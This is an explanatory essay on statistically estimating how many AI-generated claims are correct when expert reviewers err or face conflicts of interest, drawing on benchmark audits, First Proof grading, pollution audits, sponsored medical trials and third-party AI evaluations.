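When most claims are correct, a small false rejection rate can matter more than a large false acceptance rate, because reviewers have many more chances to reject a correct claim than to accept an incorrect one. With a false rejection rate of r = 6%, reviewers would accept only 94% of a batch that contained no errors.

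### Uncertainty in the corrected figure

The correction magnifies sampling error, because it divides by 1 − r − f. In the example, the 95% margin on the accepted share is 2.3 points, and dividing by 0.5 doubles it to 4.7. Uncertainty about f and r widens the interval further. If the team estimates all three rates from separate samples, the variance is approximately

Var(p̂) = [Var(â) + (1 − p)² Var(f̂) + p² Var(r̂)]/(1 − r − f)².

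Suppose f = 0.5 comes from a test in which reviewers passed 20 of 40 claims known to be wrong. The margin grows to 6.0 points, so the interval is 82% to 94%. If reviewers are also tested on 100 claims known to be correct and reject two, the estimate becomes 91.7%, with a margin of 7.6 points.

To claim only that precision is at least some value, a team can skip the second test and set r to zero, since any false rejections would only raise p. It can then combine a lower bound on a with an upper bound on f. With each bound at 97.5% confidence, the exact method gives 91.2% for a and 66.2% for f, so the lower bound on precision is (0.912 − 0.662)/(1 − 0.662), or 74%. The normal approximation gives 83%. The exact method's result is lower partly because that method is conservative, like the combined bound for strata.

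The correction is least reliable when correct claims are rare. In the study of 700 Erdős problems, reviewers accepted 13 of 200 graded responses, or 6.5%. If they had wrongly accepted 5% of the bad responses, the corrected precision would be 1.6%, and at 7% it would be negative. A result below 0% or above 100% means that the assumed error rates do not fit these reviewers and claims, or that chance has pushed the accepted share outside the range those rates allow. The formula fails when r + f = 1, because reviewers then accept correct and wrong claims equally often and their verdicts carry no information about precision.

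Both rates also depend on the kind of error in the claims. Reviewers who catch most arithmetic slips may miss most misquoted theorems, so the team cannot safely use a value of f estimated from one kind of error to correct verdicts on another. If these rates differ between strata, the team has to apply the correction within each stratum before weighting.

### How often experts miss errors

Medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in papers. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the BMJ had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two weaknesses. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported sending BMJ reviewers three papers with nine major errors each. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, and even those who then received training did only slightly better on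 the later ones.

These reviewers missed about 70% to 75% of the errors, but that rate is not the same as f, because a claim can contain several errors. If reviewers missed each fatal error 71% of the time, independently, they would pass a claim with one such error 71% of the time and a claim with three only 36% of the time. An expert verifying one specific claim will also probably look harder than a journal reviewer judging a whole paper.

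A closer match is *PaperAnchor* (2026), which studied numbers that AI agents had written into research drafts. Two AI models audited 300 of these numbers against the raw data and agreed that 13 were wrong. A human checker who recomputed the same 13 from the raw files passed six, so f was 46%, with a Wilson interval of 23% to 71%. In half of the misses, the checker had accepted narrative notes in a results file as evidence. The value of 0.5 in the worked example is therefore realistic for some kinds of review, though this assumes the two models were right about all 13 errors. Security firms that reproduce a software flaw before accepting it probably do better.

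AI-written proofs may be harder to check than human ones because their errors tend to be in the hardest steps, which the proofs gloss over. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes solutions with meticulous detail on routine steps and little on the hardest one. One solution misquoted a published theorem as covering every case instead of almost every case. Three specialists rejected the solution, but the editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

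### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions for testing language models, with reference answers written by experts. Other experts reviewed the questions before release. Several groups have since checked the answers, with the following results:

- The paper that introduced the test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reports that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a biology, chemistry and health subset. If one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, the figure is 25%.
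- FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading according to published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check accuracy fully.
- Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, examined all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.
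- *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports incorrect or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions.

The audits used different standards, so their figures are estimates of different error rates. For instance, the 1,143 revised questions include some with faults in the wording or the worked solution.

None of these figures is a false acceptance rate either, because the audits covered only questions that reviewers had already accepted. The share of accepted claims that are wrong is (1 − p)f/a, so it depends on how many wrong claims reviewers saw as well as on f. Suppose 18% of the accepted answers are wrong and reviewers rejected no correct ones. Then f was 22% if half of all submitted answers were wrong, and 66% if a quarter were. To calculate f, an auditor would need to know how many wrong answers the reviewers had rejected.

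Grading models against a wrong answer key also causes false rejections. Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the original and revised questions. Average accuracy was 7 to 10 points higher on the revised questions, and 30 to 40 points higher on those whose original wording or answer had been faulty. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* gives an example from materials science in which the key assumes a limit of 10⁷ load cycles. A model that chose 10⁶, an equally standard value, would be marked wrong however good its reasoning.

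### First Proof

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research questions that they have solved but not yet published. They released the first ten on 5 February 2026 and the solutions about a week later. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, OpenAI's chief scientist said that six of the company's ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed only five such attempts. The company had believed its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and outside analysis. Most AI-generated claims have no official solution and are not checked by many mathematicians, so a mistaken first verdict may go uncorrected for much longer.

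Google's Aletheia produced candidate solutions to six of the ten problems. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, consulted at least two mathematicians on each and counted all six as solved by majority vote. The experts disagreed only on problem 8. Three outside specialists had judged that solution correct before the deadline, but a mathematician at Google had reservations, so the team asked for more opinions, and the final vote was five to two in favor. If the Google mathematician had said nothing, the paper might have reported a unanimous vote of three.

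The seven experts essentially agreed about the mathematics of problem 8, and none reported an error. They disagreed about whether a proof with a sketchy step met the team's definition of correct, "publishable after minor revisions". More reviewers would measure the split more accurately but would not resolve it, because it comes from a vague standard.

Another Aletheia attempt, at problem 7, contained a real error, which *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes as fatal and highly concealed. The proof used a rule for multiplying Euler characteristics, which are numbers attached to geometric shapes, without the finiteness conditions the rule requires. Aletheia's checking step had classified the solution as fixable and issued a revised version. Human experts rejected it, but the problem's official comments warn about this fallacy, and reviewers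 of new claims rarely get such a hint.

The first round had no formal grading. The Harvard Mathematics Department says the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check. For the second round, they recruited 30 specialists, gave each of them research funding and brought them to Harvard for two days in June 2026. Two or three referees graded each of 39 anonymised solutions from four systems. The referees could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts. The editors then combined the verdicts on each solution into one decision.

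The editors called five solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected 19. The acceptance rate is therefore 13% if only the flawless solutions count, 44% if those needing minor revisions also count, and 51% if those needing major revisions do too. First Proof used the second threshold and gave referees a test for doubtful cases. An error was minor if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could repair it and the referee would not need to see the repair. Referees still disagreed about some solutions, but the disagreements that the editors describe did not affect whether a solution met the threshold. On one solution to problem 8, for example, referees debated between rejection and major revisions.

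Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as six or seven out of ten and attributes the range to a "somewhat murky threshold". The editors passed six of the system's solutions. On a seventh problem, a technical fault left the system with no solution, and the editors thought it plausible that the system would otherwise have succeeded.

Another 30 reviewers met in October for the third round. The best system answered nine of ten problems correctly (First Proof, 2026). Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026), so a correct proof with poor citations no longer needed a compromise grade. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that 0.5 or more counted as correct.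 The published procedures don't describe testing referees with proofs known to be false, so f is unknown even for this careful grading.

### Second verdicts and adjudication

A common remedy is to have two experts review each claim independently and send disagreements to a third, the adjudicator. If each reviewer passes half of all wrong claims and their mistakes are independent, both will pass a quarter of them. If the adjudicator always settles disagreements correctly, f falls from 50% to 25%. In a batch with 88% precision and no false rejections, the share of claims accepted then falls from 94% to 91%.

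The gain depends on how the adjudicator works. If the third expert reads the claim without seeing the objection and has the same error rates as the others, the procedure is a majority vote of three. A wrong claim then passes with probability 3f²(1 − f) + f³, which is still 50% when f is 50%. The adjudicator should therefore see the stated error and decide whether it is real. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this from a language model that judged research-level proofs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 at separating good from bad when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging specific proposed errors. People may well show a similar difference.

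Another rule is to reject a claim if either reviewer objects. This also reduces the false acceptance rate from f to f², but it nearly doubles the false rejection rate, from r to 1 − (1 − r)². When most claims in a batch are correct, the extra false rejections can outnumber the extra errors caught.

Two reviewers of the same paper often raise different points. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. On average, one human reviewer raised about 26% of the points that another had made. This low overlap makes a second review valuable, although reviewers may notice the same things and choose to mention different ones.

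The second reviewer should not see the first verdict, so that the two verdicts are independent. The grading in *RMA* (2026), a later evaluation of First Proof solutions, also hid the names of the AI systems, randomised the order of the solutions and let experts decline problems outside their field. Second reviews should cover all claims or a random selection of them, because rechecking only rejected claims can raise the accepted share but never lower it.

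### Agreement statistics

Teams often report how often two reviewers agree as evidence that their verdicts are reliable. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept the same acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 claims. Both accept 91, both reject one, and each rejects four that the other accepts. They agree on 92%, but each accepts 95%, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% and kappa is only 0.16.

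The low value may reflect the batch more than the reviewers. For two reviewers with the same error rates and independent mistakes,

κ = p(1 − p)(1 − r − f)²/(a(1 − a)).

With r = 5% and f = 20%, the same pair would produce these results:

| Precision of the batch | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 95% | 89% | 0.33 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.18 |

As precision rises, reviewers agree more often, but kappa falls. This is because when nearly all claims are correct, most rejections are mistakes, and independent reviewers seldom reject the same correct claim. Nie and colleagues point out that raw accuracy is misleading when valid solutions are rare, because a checker that rejects everything is then highly accurate.

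In *HERA* (2026), two experts graded the claims of an AI agent that measures quantum devices. They gave the same grade to 65% of the 145 items that both considered verifiable. The weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.38. Most disagreements were small, but in nine cases one expert marked an item correct and the other marked it wrong. The experts also disagreed about which items could be verified. Of all 212 items, the first expert called 24 unverifiable and the second called 51, but only eight items were on both lists. The first expert had marked 32 of the second expert's 51 as correct.

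High agreement between reviewers does not establish accuracy, because two reviewers who trust the same misleading file will pass the same wrong claims. Agreement can also be low when reviewers judge quality instead of correctness. Kim and colleagues describe experiments at NeurIPS, an AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

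### Estimating error rates from the verdicts

The overlap between two reviewers' rejections can give an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose two experts review the same 400 claims and never reject a correct one. Each rejects 24, and 12 claims are on both lists. The second expert caught half of the errors the first one found, so the second expert's detection rate is about 50%. The second expert's 24 rejections are therefore about half of the wrong claims, which puts the total at about 48 and precision at about 88%. With so few errors, the 95% margin of error on the 48 is about 14 claims. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many they catch again.

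The estimate assumes that the two experts make mistakes independently. If both find the easy errors and miss the subtle ones, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If their lists of 24 claims had 20 in common instead of 12, the estimate would be 24 × 24/20, or about 29 wrong claims, even if there were really 48.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979 that also allows for false rejections and for reviewers with different error rates. It starts with a rough guess about which claims are correct, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate precision and each reviewer's error rates. It then uses these estimates to recalculate the probability that each claim is correct, giving more weight to more accurate reviewers. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

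Two reviewers are too few to estimate the model's five unknowns, which are the precision and two error rates for each reviewer. Their verdicts form four patterns, which supply only three independent proportions. Three reviewers supply seven proportions for seven unknowns. Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, shows that only two solutions are possible with three judges whose errors are independent. The two solutions exchange correct and wrong, and a team can normally discard the one in which reviewers do worse than chance.

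Corrada-Emmanuel notes that his method can give a warning when errors are not independent, but no method can detect every failure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and 60 of those have errors so well hidden that every reviewer passes them as readily as correct claims. The verdicts would look exactly like those from a batch with 40 wrong claims. With enough data, the Dawid–Skene estimate would settle near 96%, although the true precision is 90%.

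### Planted wrong claims

A team can measure f directly by mixing claims it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' work. If reviewers pass k of the m planted claims, the estimate of f is k/m. The team can measure r in the same way by planting correct claims. Reviewers may know that some claims are planted, but they should not be able to tell which. The team must remove the planted claims before calculating the accepted share.

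It is hard to make planted claims resemble real mistakes. An altered sign in a correct proof may be easier to find than a false step that an AI system has written persuasively. The best plants are probably a mix of wrong claims from the same system, some that earlier reviewers caught the first time and some that they passed and someone later refuted. Using only the first kind would make f too low, and using only the second would make it too high. The team also has to keep refuted claims out of public view, or reviewers may recognise them. Planted claims can reveal a blind spot that all reviewers share only if someone outside the group has discovered an example.

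### Dividing a fixed budget

Second reviews and planted claims take time that experts could spend on new claims, but reviewing more new claims would reduce only the chance error. The next table compares four uses of 400 reviews when the true precision is 88% and reviewers never reject a correct claim. Each entry is the root-mean-square error of the estimate, in percentage points. The calculation assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent, that adjudicators settle every disagreement correctly without using any of the 400 reviews, and that the planted claims are as hard to judge as real errors.

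| Use of 400 reviews | f = 10% | f = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 claims, one review each | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 200 claims, two reviews each | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 133 claims, three reviews each | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 320 claims and 80 planted wrong claims, with the correction | 2.0 | 3.0 |

If reviewers catch nine out of ten errors, a small budget is better used on new claims than on second reviews. If they catch only half, single reviews without a correction give the worst result by far. Second reviews become more worthwhile with a larger budget, because chance error is already small. With 4,000 reviews and f = 10%, the error is 1.3 points with one review per claim and 0.7 with two.

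Planted claims do well in both columns, but their advantage depends on how closely they resemble the batch's real errors. A team that knows little about its reviewers could start with a few dozen planted claims and a random set of double reviews, then divide the remaining budget according to the results. If reviewers miss half of the planted claims, the team should find out why before it pays for more reviews. In the *PaperAnchor* case, an instruction not to accept narrative notes as evidence might have prevented three of the six misses.

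## Reviewers' independence and conflicts of interest

Reviewers make honest mistakes, but how often they accept a wrong claim can also depend on who hired them and what they stand to gain. A security consultant who hopes for another contract from an AI developer can raise the developer's reported precision without lying, by giving claims the benefit of the doubt whenever the evidence is unclear.

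An "independent" reviewer can mean one who has no stake in the verdict or, in the statistical sense, one whose mistakes are unrelated to those of other reviewers. Two professors with no ties to a developer may both trust the same misstated theorem in a textbook and therefore pass the same false proofs. The developer's own engineers may overlook quite different errors if they work separately, even if they all want the product to succeed.

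A shared interest tends to make each reviewer less accurate and their mistakes less independent, because it pushes them all the same way on the same doubtful claims. Suppose every reviewer friendly to the developer passes the most doubtful 30% of the wrong claims and, independently of the others, 20% of the rest. One reviewer then passes 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 44% of the wrong claims. Two reviewers both pass 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20² = 33%, compared with 0.44² = 19% if their mistakes were unrelated. Adding more friendly reviewers cannot bring the figure below 30%.

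Reviewing more claims doesn't help either. Whatever the sample size, the share that reviewers accept exceeds the precision p by (1 − p)f − pr on average, where f and r are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. If a batch has a precision of 80% and reviewers never reject a correct claim, disinterested reviewers who pass 20% of wrong claims would accept 84% of the batch. Reviewers whose conflict of interest raises f to 50% would accept 90%. With 360 of 400 claims accepted, the 95% lower confidence bound is about 87%. With 3,600 of 4,000 accepted, it is about 89%, which is further from the true 80%.

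### Where a developer can influence a review

Specialists differ in strictness, so a developer that chooses its reviewers can bias the result even if every candidate reviewer is honest. First Proof's grading showed that changing the threshold for acceptance can, by itself, move the acceptance rate by tens of percentage points. A developer could therefore raise its acceptance rate substantially by trying out several reviewers and keeping the lenient ones.

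How reviewers are paid probably matters more than how much. A fee for each confirmed flaw gives them a direct incentive to accept claims. A fee for each verdict rewards speed, so reviewers may lean towards whichever verdict takes less work to justify. Even with a flat fee, reviewers may want to please a client who could hire them again.

If the developer chooses which claims are reviewed, or can withdraw some after the sample is drawn, the result is selection bias. The developer can also influence reviewers through the material it sends with each claim, such as the model's confidence rating, a fluent explanation of why the claimed flaw is real, or a second model's verdict agreeing with the first.

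The rules for settling disputes can bias the precision estimate even when they make individual verdicts more accurate. Suppose 320 of 400 claims are correct. Reviewers wrongly reject 16 of these and wrongly accept 16 of the 80 incorrect claims, so they accept 320 in total and the reported precision of 80% is correct. The developer then appeals against every rejection, and an adjudicator who makes no mistakes restores the 16 correct claims. The number of wrong verdicts falls from 32 to 16, but the reported precision rises to 84% because nobody appealed against the wrong acceptances.

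Control over publication can also bias the estimate, even if every review is flawless. If a developer commissions five reviews, each of 100 claims drawn from a batch with 90% precision, and publishes only the most favourable, the published figure will average about 93%.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest causal evidence on these incentives comes from environmental auditing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and reported to the state regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors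 were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 under the existing system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
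- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system. The table compares the two groups. Its last row is calculated from the published estimates, on the assumption that auditors almost never reported a violation where there was none.

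| | Plant hires the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, by back-check | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, by auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Implied false acceptance rate | 65% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of soot and dust readings from boilers were over the limit, while in the back-checks 59% were over. Most of these auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

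Many audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year). When they worked under the new rules, these same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement. The plants responded by cutting their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. An AI developer that expects strict review has a similar reason to filter out weak claims before filing them.

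Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks do little if plants can still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work.

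The effect may be larger or smaller for AI-generated claims. Mathematicians and security researchers have reputations to protect, so fabrication on this scale would be surprising. But an expert deciding whether a gap in a proof is minor has more room for judgement than an auditor reading a gas meter, and a biased judgement is harder to expose than an invented reading.

### Sponsored studies in medicine

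Medicine has far more data on conflicts of interest, but less certainty about cause. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers, each comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
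| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |

A risk ratio of 1.34 means that if half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, 67% of the sponsored ones did.

Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results, in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). The risk ratios alone don't establish that, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random, and a company may prefer to pay for trials of drugs it already has reason to think will work. The same caution applies to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, in which 92% of trials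 with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are also more likely than others to have reported favourable results.

Lundh and colleagues also found, in six papers, that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often when industry had funded the study (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). This is harder to explain by the choice of drug, because a better drug would improve both the results and the conclusions. The mismatch points instead to interpretation, which is also where a reviewer of AI-generated claims has the most freedom.

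The sponsored studies were no worse than others on most standard measures of method, and they did better at blinding (keeping participants or researchers unaware of who gets which treatment). The usual checklists therefore did not detect the bias. Similarly, a published random seed and a correct confidence interval are weak evidence that the verdicts on a batch of claims were impartial.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

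Reviewers with no financial interest may still lean towards an answer they have already seen. Most of the experiments on this involve doctors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. They scored 73% and the others 85%, although everyone had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating such output critically.

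Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms while seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists did not read the images without suggestions, so the study cannot show exactly how much of the drop in accuracy the wrong suggestions caused.

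When an AI system is usually right, seeing its answer can improve decisions overall. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning et al., 2025), clinicians scored 85% when they saw an AI's opinion before forming their own, 82% when they saw it afterwards, and 75% when they used conventional resources alone. The order made no clear difference. A hospital might reasonably conclude that doctors should see the AI's opinion.

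Estimating precision is a different task, because it depends on reviewers reacting differently to correct and wrong claims. Suppose reviewers who don't see the model's verdict reject 10% of correct claims and pass 20% of wrong ones. Seeing it makes them more trusting, so they reject only 2% of correct claims but pass 50% of wrong ones. (These rates are invented.)

| True precision | Share accepted, verdict hidden | Share accepted, verdict shown |
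|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86.5% | 95.6% |
| 70% | 69.0% | 83.6% |

Showing the verdict gives a figure closer to the truth for the good batch but overstates the poor batch's precision by almost 14 points. The true difference of 25 points between the batches appears as 17.5 points when the verdict is hidden and 12 when it is shown.

Reviewers have to see each claim, which the model has presented as correct. But they rarely need to see the model's confidence rating, its severity rating or another model's opinion. When the claim is a number in a research report, they can also compute the value from the raw data before looking at the AI's figure. Working independently first takes longer, and it is impractical for a long proof, where reviewers have to check the argument itself.

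### Current arrangements

The six security firms that check findings from Anthropic's models are outside companies, but Anthropic engages them, supplies the findings and publishes the totals. According to the Anthropic dashboard, each report includes Claude's severity rating before any outside review. Unless someone removes that rating, the firms see it before they judge severity themselves.

Some features of the programme discourage leniency. The firms notify the maintainers of the affected software, who are likely to complain about false alarms. Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic hash of each reported finding's details, including the firm's severity rating if there is one, so any later change to that rating will be visible once the details are public. The hashes cannot show whether a verdict was right, but a random recheck could. If reviewers not chosen by Anthropic re-examined a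 random 200 of the 6,009 findings that the firms had confirmed by November and upheld them all, we could be 95% confident that at most about 1.5% of the confirmed findings were wrong.

The Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of research, announced a mathematics programme with OpenAI and Anthropic on 15 October, worth $15 million in money and resources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the foundation will choose among proposals and support workshops, conferences and other activities, partly to develop standards for reviewing AI-assisted results. OpenAI is giving $5 million. *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that Anthropic is giving the same amount, counting money, computing power and access to Claude.

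Because a foundation chooses the recipients, the developers don't choose the reviewers they fund. The central fund in Gujarat created the same separation. But the programme supports research proposals, and mathematicians will presumably propose to study the results that interest them. Their verdicts won't give a precision estimate unless someone also funds the review of a random sample. The applicants may also be unusually sympathetic to AI. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the Association for Human Mathematics objected in Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026), and people who share that view may not apply.

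First Proof shows how a project can take developers' money and still limit their influence. Anthropic and OpenAI helped fund its second round, along with academic institutes and foundations, and an OpenAI model was one of the systems tested. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the researchers ran every query themselves. The referees graded anonymised solutions, so a referee who wanted to favour a sponsor would have had to guess which solutions were the sponsor's.

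METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has worked with Anthropic under several sets of terms. It reviews arguments about risk, not batches of claims, but the same questions of control arise. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Readers of a series of such reviews would still face a selection problem, because they might never learn of a vetoed review.

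The terms were different for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company and took no payment, but had free use of Anthropic's models.

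METR has published conclusions that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In May, METR (2026) judged that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. These reviews are good evidence that METR is willing to criticise. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access, which a developer can decline to renew just as it can a contract.

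Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot rest on the opaque judgement of people who have seen private evidence. She also points out that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. The precision of a batch is easier to report transparently, because a reviewer can publish the batch size, the sampling method and the count of each verdict while keeping the details of unpatched flaws secret. A developer has much less reason to redact this information than the contents of the reports.

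### Published standards

Several organisations have set out what they expect of outside evaluators. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on evaluators' independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published best practices for third-party evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide whether to commission one.

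Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. These conditions are sensible but would not have been enough to prevent lenient audits in Gujarat. An audit firm there could have dozens of clients and depend on none of them, yet still attract business from all of them through a reputation for leniency.

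Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pool money for outside assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum helping to start the fund. A common fund would stop any one company from rewarding its own evaluator. The companies would still share an interest in lenient assessments, so someone other than the companies should decide which evaluators the fund pays.

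### The case for paid and inside reviewers

Refusing all payment from developers would make many reviews worse. Reproducing a software flaw can take a skilled engineer days, and few people will do that repeatedly unpaid. The new rules in Gujarat nearly doubled the auditors' pay because the old fee did not cover the cost of an honest audit. First Proof also paid its referees.

Employees have other advantages. They can see confidential reports and the model's full output, question the people who built the system, and start the same day. They can also be stricter than outsiders. It was a Google mathematician who questioned Aletheia's solution to problem 8 of First Proof.

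Outside reviewers may also have conflicts of interest. A company that sells a competing security product gains if the findings look weak, and a mathematician may be reluctant to accept a machine's proof of a conjecture she has worked on for ten years. Such reviewers could make the precision estimate too low.

A team can combine inside and outside reviewers so that each does what they are best placed to do. When employees reject one of their company's claims, they act against its interest, so their rejections are fairly credible. Their acceptances need checking. Suppose employees review a random 400 claims and accept 380, and outside reviewers then recheck a random 100 of the 380 and uphold 98. If the rejections and the outside verdicts are right, the estimated precision is

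(380/400) × (98/100) = 93.1%,

with a margin of about 3.4 points. Outside reviews of 100 claims alone would have a margin of about 5 points. If the outsiders upheld only 90, the estimate would be 85.5% and the margin 5.9 points, compared with 6.9 without the employees' work. The employees' verdicts therefore add most when they are accurate, and the recheck shows whether they are.

### Rules for a defensible review

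For the batch of 10,000 software reports, the developer could pay a university or foundation to run the review. That third party would draw 400 reports after the list had closed and assign them at random to qualified reviewers. Reviewers could decline a report because it fell outside their field or posed a conflict of interest, but only before studying it, and the report would then go to someone else.

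Random assignment also makes lenient reviewers easier to detect. Suppose each of ten reviewers gets 40 reports and one of them accepts all 40, while the others accept 85% on average. A reviewer with average standards would accept all 40 about one time in 700. If the developer had assigned the reports, it could say that this reviewer had received the easy ones.

Reviewers should receive the same fee for every verdict, including "cannot tell", and it should be high enough to cover a difficult report. Paying by the hour up to a limit may work better than a flat sum when reports vary greatly in length. Reviewers should see the report and the evidence needed to test it, but not the model's confidence or severity ratings. If the developer wants to contest a verdict, it should submit its argument in writing, and an adjudicator chosen by the third party should examine an equal share of acceptances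 and rejections, drawn at random.

A second reviewer, unaware of the first verdict, should repeat a random fifth of the reviews, or 80 in this case. Reviewers should know that some reviews will be repeated, but not which ones. If a reviewer knowingly passes five bad reports, the chance that at least one is reviewed again is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. For ten, it is 89%. Future assignments should depend on how well a reviewer's verdicts hold up, not on how many claims the reviewer accepts.

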